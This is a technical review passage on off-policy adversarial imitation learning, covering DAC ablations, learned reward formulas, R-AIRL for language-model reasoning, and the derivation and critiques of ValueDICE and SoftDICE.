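Adding expert transitions to the policy's updates helped little. On Humanoid, even one expert transition for every 256 of the learner's significantly hurt performance. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the discriminator overfitted to the demonstrations and rewarded these transitions too highly.

With the absorbing state, the log-ratio reward did best on every task with demonstrations from controllers, and log D was slightly worse. The reward −log(1 − D) lagged on Humanoid and the pen task. The treatment of episode endings can therefore reverse the ranking of the rewards, since −log(1 − D) led by a wide margin only without the absorbing state.

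Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant with no explicit regulariser. This was surprising because *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) had concluded that off-policy methods need a gradient penalty. Regularisation did help on Humanoid and the hand tasks, and the best method overall was spectral normalisation, which rescales the discriminator's weights to limit how fast its output can change. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, on a par with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights. Dropout and weight decay are standard in supervised learning, but both needed unusually strong settings here, such as dropping half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units.

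Part of the disagreement may come from the learning rate. A discriminator with no regulariser did best at a rate of 10⁻⁶, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Discriminators with a gradient penalty or spectral normalisation were much less sensitive to the rate. A discriminator that learns slowly can't overfit as quickly, so a low rate may have a similar effect to a regulariser. An experiment that fixed the discriminator's rate at a value typical for the policy would make the penalty look necessary.

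Observation normalisation often had a larger effect than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm. It rescales each input to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using statistics either from the demonstrations or from the learner's data. It greatly improved results on some tasks and greatly worsened them on others, and the better source of statistics also varied. Two papers that compare reward formulas but normalise their inputs differently could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

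### Human demonstrations

The door and hammer tasks allowed Orsini and colleagues to change the demonstrator and leave the task as it was. The best reward wasn't the only setting that changed with it:

| Choice | Trained controller | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | log-ratio | −log(1 − D) |
| Discriminator's input | states and actions | states only |
| Discriminator's hidden layer | size matters little | smaller is better |
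| Regularisation | useful | more useful |
| Discriminator's learning rate | higher | lower |

People behave less regularly than controllers. They may pause to think, so the most common action in a state can be to do nothing, while the action that matters is rare. In the recordings, the demonstrators also decided when they had finished, but the learner's episodes always lasted exactly 200 steps. The learner might therefore need to make the same movement at a different speed, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that the recorded actions then mislead the discriminator.

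PUGAIL, the regulariser that did best on the human tasks, assumes that a fixed share of the learner's transitions are as good as the expert's, and adjusts the discriminator's loss accordingly. This assumption makes sense for a replay buffer, where an improving learner's good transitions accumulate alongside its early failures.

It's hard to say which of these differences would hold elsewhere, because there are only two tasks and some of the hammer recordings may show failed attempts. But the differences do show that a method tuned on demonstrations from controllers, which the standard benchmarks use, can be poorly tuned for human demonstrations.

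### Two later off-policy designs

In *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, Sen and Bhatnagar (2025) remove the separate discriminator because training three networks against one another can be unstable. They set the reward to 0 for the expert's pairs and −log 2 for everything in the replay buffer, then train the Q-function directly on these fixed values. To stabilize training, they take the minimum of two Q-value estimates, as TD3 does. They also limit the policy network's output to the range of allowed actions, which avoids wasting samples on actions the simulator would clip.

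On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, the agent reached a return of about 300, the expert's level, within 200,000 environment steps. GAIL learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower return. The test covers one task. It gives the learner 100 complete expert trajectories, so it shows little about learning from few demonstrations. The baseline was on-policy GAIL, so the test does not show whether the method improves on DAC. Sen and Bhatnagar acknowledge that returns varied widely during training.

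Off-policy learning doesn't always save time. In *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning*, Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to move like a dog, using under two seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd walking and trotting. Their discriminator compares pairs of successive states, since the recordings contain no robot actions. The reward weights imitation at 0.6 and a walking task at 0.4. They replaced PPO, the usual optimiser for this method, with SAC and a replay buffer.

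The SAC version earned a higher imitation reward than the PPO version and a slightly higher task reward, on flat ground and on waves up to 3 cm high, but it took longer to train. Learning both gaits took about 6 billion simulated steps over 40 hours, with 4,096 copies of the robot running in parallel. The imitation scores are hard to compare because each run's own discriminator produced them, so a higher score could come from better imitation or from a weaker discriminator. The measured joint movements stayed close to the dog's, which is better evidence of imitation but doesn't show an advantage over PPO.

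Lessa and colleagues plan to add a small second buffer of recent transitions and sample from it more often. They aim to follow the current policy and the changing reward more closely without forgetting older experience. This is a compromise between DAC's full buffer and the short window in the proof by Chen and colleagues.

### A reward formula found by search

Chirra and colleagues discovered the S-shaped reward through an evolutionary search that started with the four standard formulas. In each generation, they gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini pairs of formulas as program code, along with their scores, and prompted it to write new ones that combined the strengths of both. They trained a policy with each candidate and measured the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, which is roughly the effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The best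 candidates formed the next generation. The search took three hours.

The resulting method, DAIL, reduced this distance by 20% compared with −log(1 − D), the best of the starting formulas. Chirra and colleagues then tested it on games and simulated robots that the search had not used, with ten demonstrations, subsampling and 16 random seeds. On the other MinAtar games, it beat all four standard rewards on every summary measure. The robot results were closer, with DAIL having the highest mean but a slightly lower median than the log-ratio reward.

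A second run of the search on the same game produced very similar curves, and DAIL's formula ranked among the top five in a run on another game, Breakout, so the formula's shape doesn't seem to be an accident of one search. Policies trained with DAIL were also less random than those trained with −log(1 − D), and about as random as those trained on the true reward.

It is still unclear how well DAIL works with a replay buffer. Chirra and colleagues used on-policy methods throughout, with PPO for the search for its reward formula and most tests, and A2C for one further test. The formula gives almost no reward at the log-ratios that random behaviour had in those tests. In off-policy training, the log-ratio compares the expert with the whole buffer, including the worst early policies. The same behaviour could then have a different log-ratio, and the formula's cut-off might fall in the wrong place.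 The formula also stays fixed throughout training, and Chirra and colleagues suggest that a formula that adapts to the stage of training might do better.

### Replaying reasoning traces

Language models can learn to reason by imitating worked solutions. The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, is behavioural cloning applied to text, in which the model learns to predict the expert's next token (a word or part of a word). *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) instead uses an adversarial method called R-AIRL. The policy is a language model, the actions are tokens, and the discriminator is a second language model that gives each token a log-ratio reward.

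R-AIRL labels traces by their final answers, because a discriminator that only had to separate the expert's text from the model's could learn to recognise the expert's style. The positive examples are the expert's traces and any of the model's traces that reach the same answer as the expert. The negative examples are traces with a different answer, plus expert traces with inserted errors, such as a flipped arithmetic sign.

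Both kinds of example go into replay buffers that hold the 50 most recent batches. After 250 warm-up steps for the discriminator, training runs for 400 rounds, each with three discriminator updates and one policy update. Only the discriminator reuses old data. The policy learns on-policy with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question (eight here) and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

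Replay is less of a problem here than in DAC. An old trace that reached the wrong answer is still a valid negative example, whichever version of the model produced it. DAC, by contrast, labels every stored transition as non-expert, even those in which the learner acted as the expert would.

The table gives the percentage of test questions that three small open models answered correctly in one attempt. The learned reward is the version that scores only the last token and applies that score to the whole trace. The last column gives results for models trained with a program that checks the answer.

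| Test | Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned reward | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason (medicine) | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
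| | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

The learned reward beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, but only the gains on GSM8K are large compared with the margins of error of around two points. Rewarding every token separately was less stable. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K to 38.4%, which Fanconi and colleagues attribute to the discriminator's mistakes on individual tokens.

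The paper describes the method as needing no external verifier. But when a question has one right answer, checking for agreement with the expert's answer gives nearly the same information as a verifier. In an ablation on GSM8K with a smaller model, accuracy was 31% without the agreement rule and 56% with it. Much of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning may therefore come from checking answers rather than from matching the expert's reasoning.

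The discriminator is also useful after training. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and kept the one with the highest reward, which did better than choosing one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the Qwen2.5-7B model that had fallen to 38.4%, but that model still finished well below supervised fine-tuning. To test the reward more directly, they inserted one error into a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With a reward for every token, the drop came within seven tokens of the error in up to 80.6% of cases, compared with about 33% by chance.

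Fanconi and colleagues attribute stable training to the buffers, the extra discriminator updates and a limit on reward size. In their ablations, the reward limit mattered little, and they did not test training without the buffers.

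## ValueDICE: matching distributions without on-policy samples

DAC trains its discriminator on a replay buffer, so its reward compares the expert with a mixture of past policies. ValueDICE, which Kostrikov and colleagues published in 2019, a year after DAC, compares the expert with the current policy without needing new data from that policy. It rewrites the KL divergence between their occupancy measures in a form that can be estimated from expert demonstrations and a set of starting states. A value function in this form replaces the discriminator, the reward and the critic.

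"DICE" stands for distribution correction estimation, a family of methods that estimate ratios of occupancy measures from off-policy data.

### The KL divergence as a minimisation

The derivation starts from a formula named after the mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan:

−D_KL(d^π‖d^E) = min_x { log E_{d^E}[e^{x(s,a)}] − E_{d^π}[x(s,a)] }.

Here x can be any function that assigns a number to each state-action pair. To find the best one, set the derivative with respect to x(s, a) to zero:

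d^E(s, a) e^{x(s,a)} / E_{d^E}[e^x] − d^π(s, a) = 0.

The solution is

x*(s, a) = log(d^π(s, a)/d^E(s, a)) + C,

where C is the same for every pair. Putting x* back into the formula makes the first term C and the second D_KL(d^π‖d^E) + C, so their difference is −D_KL(d^π‖d^E), as it should be.

Apart from the constant, x* is the negative of the log-ratio reward, so it is a cost. One could train x in place of GAIL's discriminator and use −x as the reward, but Kostrikov and colleagues see no clear advantage in that because the second expectation still requires samples from the current policy.

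### The change of variables from DualDICE

The same obstacle had come up in a different problem. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, wanted to estimate how well a new policy would perform, using only data that other, unknown policies had collected. This is useful in medicine, for example, where trying out a new policy may be risky. If the logged data has the distribution d^D, the ratio d^π/d^D shows how much weight to give each logged reward. This ratio is the function x that minimises

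½ E_{d^D}[x(s, a)²] − E_{d^π}[x(s, a)],

but the second expectation again requires samples from the new policy.

Nachum and colleagues removed it by writing x in terms of another function, ν:

x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)], with s′ drawn from P(·|s, a) and a′ from π(·|s′).

This is the Bellman equation with x in place of the reward. For every bounded x, it has exactly one bounded solution ν, the expected discounted sum of x under π, so searching over bounded ν is equivalent to searching over bounded x.

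The average of x over the policy's occupancies now simplifies:

E_{d^π}[x] = (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥0} γ^t E[ν(s_t, a_t) − γ ν(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})]

= (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥0} γ^t E[ν(s_t, a_t)] − (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥1} γ^t E[ν(s_t, a_t)]

= (1 − γ) E[ν(s_0, a_0)].

The two sums are identical except that the second lacks the term for t = 0, so all the other terms cancel. This turns an average over everything the policy visits into an average over its first step. Estimating that average requires only starting states and the policy's actions in them.

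We can check this quickly on the three-state task by using the expert as the policy, setting γ = 0.9, and giving ν the arbitrary values 5, 3 and 1.

| State | ν | x = ν − 0.9ν′ | Occupancy | Occupancy × x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 5 | 5 − 2.7 = 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| s2 | 3 | 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 | 0.09 | 0.189 |
| Absorbing state | 1 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.081 |

The last column adds up to 0.5, which is (1 − γ) times the value of ν at the start, or 0.1 × 5. Changing the 3 to 30 would leave the total at 0.5, because the contribution of s2 would rise by as much as that of s1 would fall.

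### The objective and the role of ν

DualDICE holds the policy fixed. Kostrikov and colleagues put its change of variables into the Donsker-Varadhan formula and optimise the policy as well:

max_π min_ν J(π, ν), where

J(π, ν) = log E_{d^E}[exp(ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)])] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s_0, a_0)].

For a given policy, the minimum over ν is −D_KL(d^π‖d^E), so maximising over π brings the learner's occupancies closer to the expert's. The first expectation uses the expert's transitions and the second uses starting states. The policy affects the objective only through the actions a′ and a_0, and sampling them requires no interaction with the environment.

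With the constant C set to zero, the best ν for a given policy satisfies

ν*(s, a) = log(d^π(s, a)/d^E(s, a)) + γ E[ν*(s′, a′)].

This is the equation for a Q-function in which each step has the penalty log(d^π/d^E). So ν* gives the total discounted penalty for taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and the policy improves by choosing actions with a lower ν. DAC learns a reward with one network and fits two critics to it, whereas ValueDICE learns the value function directly with a single network. Its implicit reward is γE[ν(s′, a′)] − ν(s, a), which the algorithm never needs as a separate quantity.

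The gradient shows how expert data can stand in for the learner's own. For a fixed ν, the gradient of J with respect to the policy is

−γ E_{d^E}[w(s, a) ν(s′, a′) ∇log π(a′|s′)] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s_0, a_0) ∇log π(a_0|s_0)],

where w(s, a) = e^{x(s,a)} / E_{d^E}[e^x]. When ν is optimal, w equals d^π/d^E, which is the importance weight that turns an average over the expert's pairs into an average over the learner's. DAC leaves out weights of this kind because they are hard to estimate, whereas here they come with ν. By the flow condition, the two terms then combine into −E_{d^π}[ν(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)], the ordinary on-policy gradient for reducing the cost ν. Nachum and Dai derive this property for a whole class of objectives. It holds only when ν is optimal for the current policy, and in practice ValueDICE alternates between updates to ν and π without waiting for ν to converge, much as GAIL does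 with its discriminator.

Nachum and Dai also show how ValueDICE relates to offline reinforcement learning. One way to learn from a fixed dataset is to maximise the return minus the KL divergence from the policy's occupancies to the dataset's. The same steps give an objective like J with the reward inside the exponent. If the reward is zero and the dataset is the expert's, this objective becomes ValueDICE's, with ν as the negative of the Q-function.

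The objective doesn't determine the constant C. Adding k to ν everywhere raises the first term of J by (1 − γ)k and lowers the second by the same amount, so ν may contain an arbitrary penalty or bonus per step. As with GAIL's rewards, such a constant is harmless only if every episode lasts forever. ValueDICE therefore needs absorbing states, which Kostrikov and colleagues handle much as DAC does.

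### Actions the expert never takes

For the change of variables, Nachum and colleagues require the logged data to include every pair that the new policy visits, with a bounded ratio d^π/d^D. A large log from many different policies may well satisfy this. In ValueDICE the data are the expert's demonstrations, and Kostrikov and colleagues assume that log(d^π/d^E) is bounded everywhere. This means the learner must visit only pairs that the expert visits, a condition that an untrained learner almost never meets.

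In the three-state task, any policy that turns back at s2 with probability p > 0 violates the assumption. If ν for turning back rises by 10 and ν at s1 rises by 9p, the two changes cancel in the exponent at s1, and no other demonstrated pair involves either value. But the second term of J falls by 0.1 × 9p. Repeating this lowers J without limit, so the inner minimisation has no solution. This agrees with the KL divergence, which is infinite for such a policy.

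The failure still has a useful effect, because as ν for turning back rises, the policy's updates make turning back less likely. But the size of ν then depends on how long training has run and how strongly the network is regularised, and no longer on the mismatch between learner and expert.

### Mixing in the replay buffer

Kostrikov and colleagues add replay data because a few demonstrations contain little variety. With d^RB as the buffer's distribution, they replace the original divergence with

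D_KL((1 − α)d^π + α d^RB ‖ (1 − α)d^E + α d^RB),

where α = 0.1. The objective becomes

J_mix(π, ν) = log E_{d^mix}[e^x] − (1 − α)(1 − γ) E[ν(s_0, a_0)] − α E_{d^RB}[x],

with d^mix = (1 − α)d^E + α d^RB and x = ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)] as before. The last term doesn't reduce to the first step, because the buffer's pairs come from older policies, but a program can sample it directly.

The buffer appears on both sides of the comparison, so it doesn't change the best policy. At every state-action pair, the two mixtures differ by (1 − α)(d^π − d^E), so they are equal only if d^π equals d^E, whatever the buffer contains. In DAC, the buffer appears on only one side.

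In the earlier obstacle example, once the buffer was evenly split, DAC's reward gave a learner that always went right no reason to change. In ValueDICE, that learner's mixture goes right with probability 0.95, and the expert's does so with probability 0.5. The penalty is log(0.95/0.5) = 0.64 for going right and log(0.05/0.5) = −2.30 for going left, which pushes the learner back towards the left.

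Mixing also fixes the support problem for any pair in the buffer. If the buffer holds the learner's own recent behaviour, the ratio of the mixtures can't exceed 1/α = 10, so the penalty for any step is at most log 10 = 2.30. The table shows the result for the memoryless version of the looper, which turns back at s2 with probability 0.55, when the buffer holds only the looper's own data.

| State and action | Cost without mixing | Cost with α = 0.1 | ν with α = 0.1 |
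|---|---|---|---|
| s1, go to s2 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 1.61 |
| s2, back to s1 | infinite | 2.30 | 3.75 |
| s2, go to goal | −0.21 | −0.19 | −1.92 |
| Absorbing state | −0.21 | −0.19 | −1.92 |

At s2, ν is much lower for going to the goal than for turning back, so a policy update moves the looper towards the expert's choice. The divergence between the mixtures is 0.16, which equals 0.1 times the value of ν at the start. Without mixing, the divergence would be infinite.

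### The ring task

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the method on a small task whose states form a ring. In each state the agent can move one step clockwise or anticlockwise. The demonstrations cover only states 0, 1 and 2, so they don't show what the expert would do in the other states.

ValueDICE nevertheless learned to head for states 1 and 2 from anywhere on the ring and then alternate between them. This policy matches the expert's occupancies as closely as possible. Behavioural cloning has no examples for the other states, so the agent would not learn to return from them.

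The costs in the previous table explain why the agent returns to the demonstrated states. Suppose again that the buffer holds the agent's own recent data, so each step outside the demonstrated pairs costs 2.30. If the nearest demonstrated state is three steps away in one direction and five in the other, the discounted cost at γ = 0.9 is 6.24 for the three-step route and 9.43 for the five-step route. An agent that minimises the total cost takes the shorter route.

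In the original objective, the policy appears only in the starting states and in the states that follow a demonstrated state-action pair, so the objective doesn't depend on what the policy does anywhere else. Kostrikov and colleagues say the main advantage of replay mixing is that it brings ν-values from outside the demonstrations into the objective, so the learner can find actions that lead back to demonstrated states. On a small ring, an agent soon visits every state, but in a large environment it can learn to recover only from mistakes like those in its replay buffer.

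In a second test on the ring, the expert chose its actions at random. The task is small enough to compute D_KL(d^π‖d^E) exactly, and this divergence fell during training. This confirms that the max-min procedure can reduce the divergence it was derived from, at least when ν and π are small enough to store in a table.

### The practical algorithm

The published method alternates between collecting a transition and updating the two networks. In the pseudocode below, δ is ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′) for one sampled transition.

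```
Start with an expert buffer R_E, an empty replay buffer R,
a value network ν, a policy π, and α = 0.1.

Repeat:
  Take one step with π and add (s, a, s′) to R.
  Four times:
    Sample a batch of (s, a, s′) from R.
    Sample a batch of (s_E, a_E, s_E′) from R_E,
      each with a starting state s_0 from the same trajectory.
    Sample actions a′, a_E′ and a_0 from π
      at the states s′, s_E′ and s_0.

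    δ   = ν(s, a)     − γ ν(s′, a′)
    δ_E = ν(s_E, a_E) − γ ν(s_E′, a_E′)

    J_log    = log( mean[ (1 − α) exp(δ_E) + α exp(δ) ] )
    J_linear = mean[ (1 − α)(1 − γ) ν(s_0, a_0) + α δ ]

    Update ν by a gradient step that lowers J_log − J_linear.
    Update π by a gradient step that raises J_log − J_linear.
```

Setting α to zero removes the replay buffer from both formulas. The algorithm then runs on the demonstrations alone, without access to the environment.

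Discounting gives most of the weight to the beginning of a trajectory. At γ = 0.99, the second half of a 1,000-step demonstration gets less than 1% of it. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore treat every state in a trajectory as the start of a shorter trajectory, for both the expert and the learner. They argue that this leaves the best policy unchanged, because the expert remains an expert from any starting state. This holds if the learner can match the expert exactly. Otherwise, the choice of starting states affects which mismatches count most.

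Both networks have two hidden layers of 256 units. The value network, ν, has a gradient penalty like the one in DAC's discriminator. The policy network has orthogonal regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weight vectors within a layer close to perpendicular, with a coefficient of 10⁻⁴. The policy's learning rate is 10⁻⁵, a hundredth of the rate for ν, which helps ν keep up with the policy.

Arenz and Neumann point out that a max-min problem like this one may need careful tuning to keep policy updates small. Their alternative, O-NAIL, learns ν in the same way but chooses the new policy to maximise, at each demonstrated state, the average over its own actions of

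−ν(s, a) + log π_old(a|s) − log π(a|s).

The last two terms are the same penalty as in their analysis of AIRL, and they give the same guarantee for large updates if ν is exact and the new policy scores at least as well as the old one in every state. On HalfCheetah, ValueDICE worked best with five updates of ν for each policy update, while O-NAIL used 1,000 updates of ν followed by 10,000 of the policy.

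### Two sources of biased gradients

The derivation is exact, but the program estimates J from small batches, and two of these estimates are biased.

The logarithm causes the first bias. Suppose e^x is 1 for half of the expert's pairs and 3 for the other half. The logarithm of the average is log 2 = 0.69, but averaging the logarithms of the means of random batches of two gives about 0.62. The error shrinks as batches grow. Kostrikov and colleagues tried a standard correction, which keeps moving averages across batches, and found that it made almost no difference.

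Leaving out the logarithm would remove this bias, since

−D_KL(d^π‖d^E) = min_x { E_{d^E}[e^x] − E_{d^π}[x] } − 1

is also true. But Kostrikov and colleagues got poor results with this form in early experiments. A likely reason is the size of the gradients. Without the logarithm, a pair with x = 10 has a weight of about 22,000. With it, the weights in a batch are divided by their mean, so none can exceed the batch size. *DexDICE* (2026), a later offline method in the same family, also uses the logarithmic form for numerical stability. It doesn't update its policy through ν, however. It uses ν to compute a weight for each recorded pair and then clones the weighted data.

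The second bias arises because the exponent contains an average over all the states that could follow a pair, but a recording contains only one of them. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a next pair where ν is 0 or one where ν is 2, and γ = 0.9. The correct factor is e^{−0.9} = 0.41. If the program uses only the recorded next state, the factor averages (1 + e^{−1.8})/2 = 0.58. More demonstrations don't reduce this error, because each transition still has only one recorded next state. The policy's random choice of a′ has a similar effect, though a program could reduce it by sampling several actions.

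This is a form of the double-sampling problem in reinforcement learning, where an unbiased estimate would need two independent next states from the same state-action pair. Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, face it when they estimate a policy's value from recorded data. Squaring the Bellman error would put the average over next states inside a nonlinear function, so they multiply the error by a set of test functions instead, which keeps the estimate linear.

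DualDICE has a similar solution. It uses the identity

½y² = max_ζ (ζy − ½ζ²)

and learns ζ as a second function of the state and action. Because y appears only linearly on the right, one next state is enough for an unbiased estimate. The corresponding identity for ValueDICE would be e^y = max_{ζ>0} (ζy − ζ log ζ + ζ). Kostrikov and colleagues left this step out, which avoids a third network and another layer of optimisation, and report that the simpler estimate did well on their benchmarks.

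Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*, note that many popular benchmarks, including the MuJoCo tasks, have deterministic transitions. In these tasks the recorded next state is the only possible one, so the bias from random transitions is zero. ValueDICE's good results on those benchmarks therefore don't show that it can do without the correction in an environment with random transitions, such as traffic.

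Chang and colleagues' own algorithm, AILBoost, avoids the nested average by returning to a discriminator and a replay buffer. Unlike DAC, it keeps all its past policies as an ensemble. Each new policy gets a fixed weight α, the weights of all older policies are multiplied by 1 − α, and the data in the buffer have the same weights as the policies that produced them. The discriminator compares the expert with the ensemble, which the algorithm also returns at the end. To use the ensemble, the agent picks one policy at random at the start of each episode, which avoids DAC's problem in the obstacle example in the same way as the model-based algorithm of Li and colleagues. The drawback is that the agent has to store many policies. AILBoost did better than ValueDICE on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, but those tasks are also deterministic, so the result can't be due to its handling of random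 transitions.

### SoftDICE

*SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) makes three criticisms of ValueDICE. One is that its gradients are biased, which Kostrikov and colleagues had acknowledged.

Another concerns replay mixing. Since the KL divergence is convex, the divergence between the mixtures is at most (1 − α) times the original. The mixtures are equal only when d^π = d^E, so reducing their divergence to zero would recover the expert's policy. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that minimising it doesn't guarantee this is therefore too strong if the minimisation succeeds completely. But training always stops short of that, and a small divergence between the mixtures can then hide a large mismatch between d^π and d^E. The looper is an extreme case, with a divergence of 0.16 with mixing and infinity without it.

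Their remaining objection is to the change of variables. The cancellation that leaves (1 − γ)E[ν(s_0, a_0)] requires a process that never stops. If the sum ends at step T, a term is left over:

(1 − γ)E[ν(s_0, a_0)] − (1 − γ)γ^T E[ν(s_T, a_T)].

Sun and colleagues say that absorbing states don't solve this, because ν may not be zero there. The three-state task suggests otherwise. If the sum stops when the expert reaches the goal, at T = 2, the total is 0.230 + 0.189 = 0.419. The missing 0.081 equals the leftover term, 0.1 × 0.81 × 1, which is also what the absorbing state contributes in the full calculation, where the agent stays in that state forever. The objection therefore applies to a program that adds the absorbing state but ends the process there, and less to one that treats the absorbing state as leading to itself, as DAC's wrapper does.

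SoftDICE replaces the KL divergence with the earth-mover distance, also called the Wasserstein distance:

max_f { E_{d^E}[f(s, a)] − E_{d^π}[f(s, a)] },

where f can't change by more than the distance between two pairs. This distance is finite even if the learner does things the expert never does, so the support problem disappears. It contains no logarithm or exponential either. After the same change of variables, and with a bonus for random actions, the objective is

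min_π max_f E_{d^E}[f(s, a) − γ(1 − e)f(s′, a′) + β log π(a′|s′)] − (1 − γ)E[f(s_0, a_0)].

e is 1 if the episode ends at this step and 0 otherwise, and β sets the strength of the bonus. Because f is positive for expert-like behaviour, it acts as a Q-function for a reward instead of a cost. The formula is linear in f, so gradients estimated from small batches and single sampled next states are unbiased.

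The factor 1 − e sets the value after the end of an episode to zero. In the three-state check, x at s2 becomes 3, and 0.230 + 0.09 × 3 is again 0.5, so the cancellation works. But the same convention caused reward bias in GAIL and AIRL, so a mostly positive f could produce survival bias. The experiments couldn't reveal this bias because they used four simulated robots that should keep moving as long as possible.

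In theory, the earth-mover distance limits how fast the difference f(s, a) − γE[f(s′, a′)] can change, but the gradient penalty in SoftDICE's program limits how fast f itself can change. The quantity SoftDICE minimises therefore only loosely matches the earth-mover distance.

Sun and colleagues tested SoftDICE offline with one complete demonstration and five random seeds. It reached the expert's level on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper in fewer than 50,000 gradient updates. On Ant and HalfCheetah, it stayed close to that level, while ValueDICE's performance dropped sharply as training went on. Neither method reached the expert's level on Walker2d. When the learner could also interact with the environment, with α = 0.1 for both methods, ValueDICE improved, but SoftDICE was still better on Ant and HalfCheetah.

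Sun and colleagues suggest that biased gradients may have caused ValueDICE's decline, but their ablation on Ant makes this doubtful. SoftDICE without the bonus for random actions declined similarly, although its objective has no logarithm or exponential to bias the gradients. The lack of a bonus doesn't fully explain the decline either, because adding it to ValueDICE as an extra loss didn't bring its results up to SoftDICE's. SoftDICE's objective and the bonus seem to have worked only in combination, and Sun and colleagues had tuned β separately for Ant, to 0.2 instead of the 0.01 they used elsewhere.

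## Does ValueDICE beat behavioural cloning?

Without its replay buffer, ValueDICE learns from the same data as behavioural cloning. If it still imitates better, the gain must come from how it uses the data. Kostrikov and colleagues reported such a gain, but later work suggests much of it came from a weak cloning baseline.

### The original results

The original tests used MuJoCo tasks, Ho and Ermon's expert recordings and ten random seeds. With one expert trajectory, ValueDICE matched or beat DAC on every task except Walker2d, where it converged to a slightly worse policy. Behavioural cloning usually fell short of the expert, and GAIL made no progress within the allowed number of steps.

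With ten trajectories, ValueDICE learned faster than DAC, but behavioural cloning also reached the expert's level. Cloning takes no environment steps, so with this much data ValueDICE's speed was an advantage only over the other online methods.

Kostrikov and colleagues also ran an offline test with one trajectory and α = 0. ValueDICE still did better than behavioural cloning when both policies had the same orthogonal regularisation.

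The single trajectory in these tests was complete, so at 1,000 steps it contained five times as many state-action pairs as the four subsampled trajectories in GAIL's tests.

### No guidance away from the demonstrations

Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, argue that offline ValueDICE can't benefit from distribution matching. Without replay data, its objective, like that of behavioural cloning, doesn't depend on what the policy does outside the demonstrated states. On the ring, for example, the learner would have no reason to move either way from state 5.

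They support the argument with two theorems about tasks small enough to store in a table. The first sets γ to zero. If every demonstrated state counts as a starting state, the objective becomes

J(π, ν) = log E_{d^E}[e^{ν(s,a)}] − E_{s∼d^E, a∼π}[ν(s, a)].

Li and colleagues prove that the cloned policy is one of the best policies for this objective. They don't prove that it is the only one. The Donsker-Varadhan formula gives a slightly stronger result, because the minimum over ν is

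−E_{s∼d^E}[D_KL(π(·|s)‖π^E(·|s))].

Behavioural cloning minimises the same divergence with its arguments swapped. Both versions are zero only if the policy matches the recorded actions in every demonstrated state, and neither depends on what the policy does in other states.

The theorem doesn't cover the usual setting, γ = 0.99, in which the objective also links each state to the next. Li and colleagues expect the same conclusion there but say it is hard to prove. In the three-state task with γ = 0.9, only the expert's policy has a finite score, which is consistent with their expectation.

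Their second theorem replaces the KL divergence with the ℓ1 distance, which is always finite:

min_π Σ_t Σ_{s,a} |d_t^π(s, a) − d_t^E(s, a)|.

d_t is the distribution of state-action pairs at step t. d_t^E comes from a single expert trajectory, so it puts all its weight on one pair at each step. The distance at each step is then twice the probability that the learner is not on that pair. By the theorem, the cloned policy minimises the sum of these distances over all steps.

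This theorem doesn't directly cover ValueDICE, which uses a different divergence. The theorem's formal version also requires the policy to act uniformly at random in every undemonstrated state. It therefore assumes that an offline learner has no information about those states, whereas a neural network extrapolates from similar ones.

The theorem also allows random transitions, but in that case it can fail. Suppose the expert's first action leads to the next demonstrated state only one time in ten and otherwise to a dead end, while another action always leads to that demonstrated state. If nothing else is random, the clone's distances over three steps are 0, 1.8 and 1.8, totalling 3.6. A policy that starts with the other action has distances of 2, 0 and 0, totalling 2. The proof bounds an action's effect on one later step, but the effects on all later steps add up. With deterministic transitions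 the theorem holds, because the expert's action always leads to the next demonstrated state. In the counterexample, an offline learner still couldn't find the better policy, because it has no data on where the other action leads.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) make a different argument in *Of Moments and Matching*. They put cloning and ValueDICE in one class because both compare the learner's actions with the expert's in the states the expert visits. The worst-case loss for this class grows as εT², as in Ross and Bagnell's bound, but ε is now the average mismatch per step.

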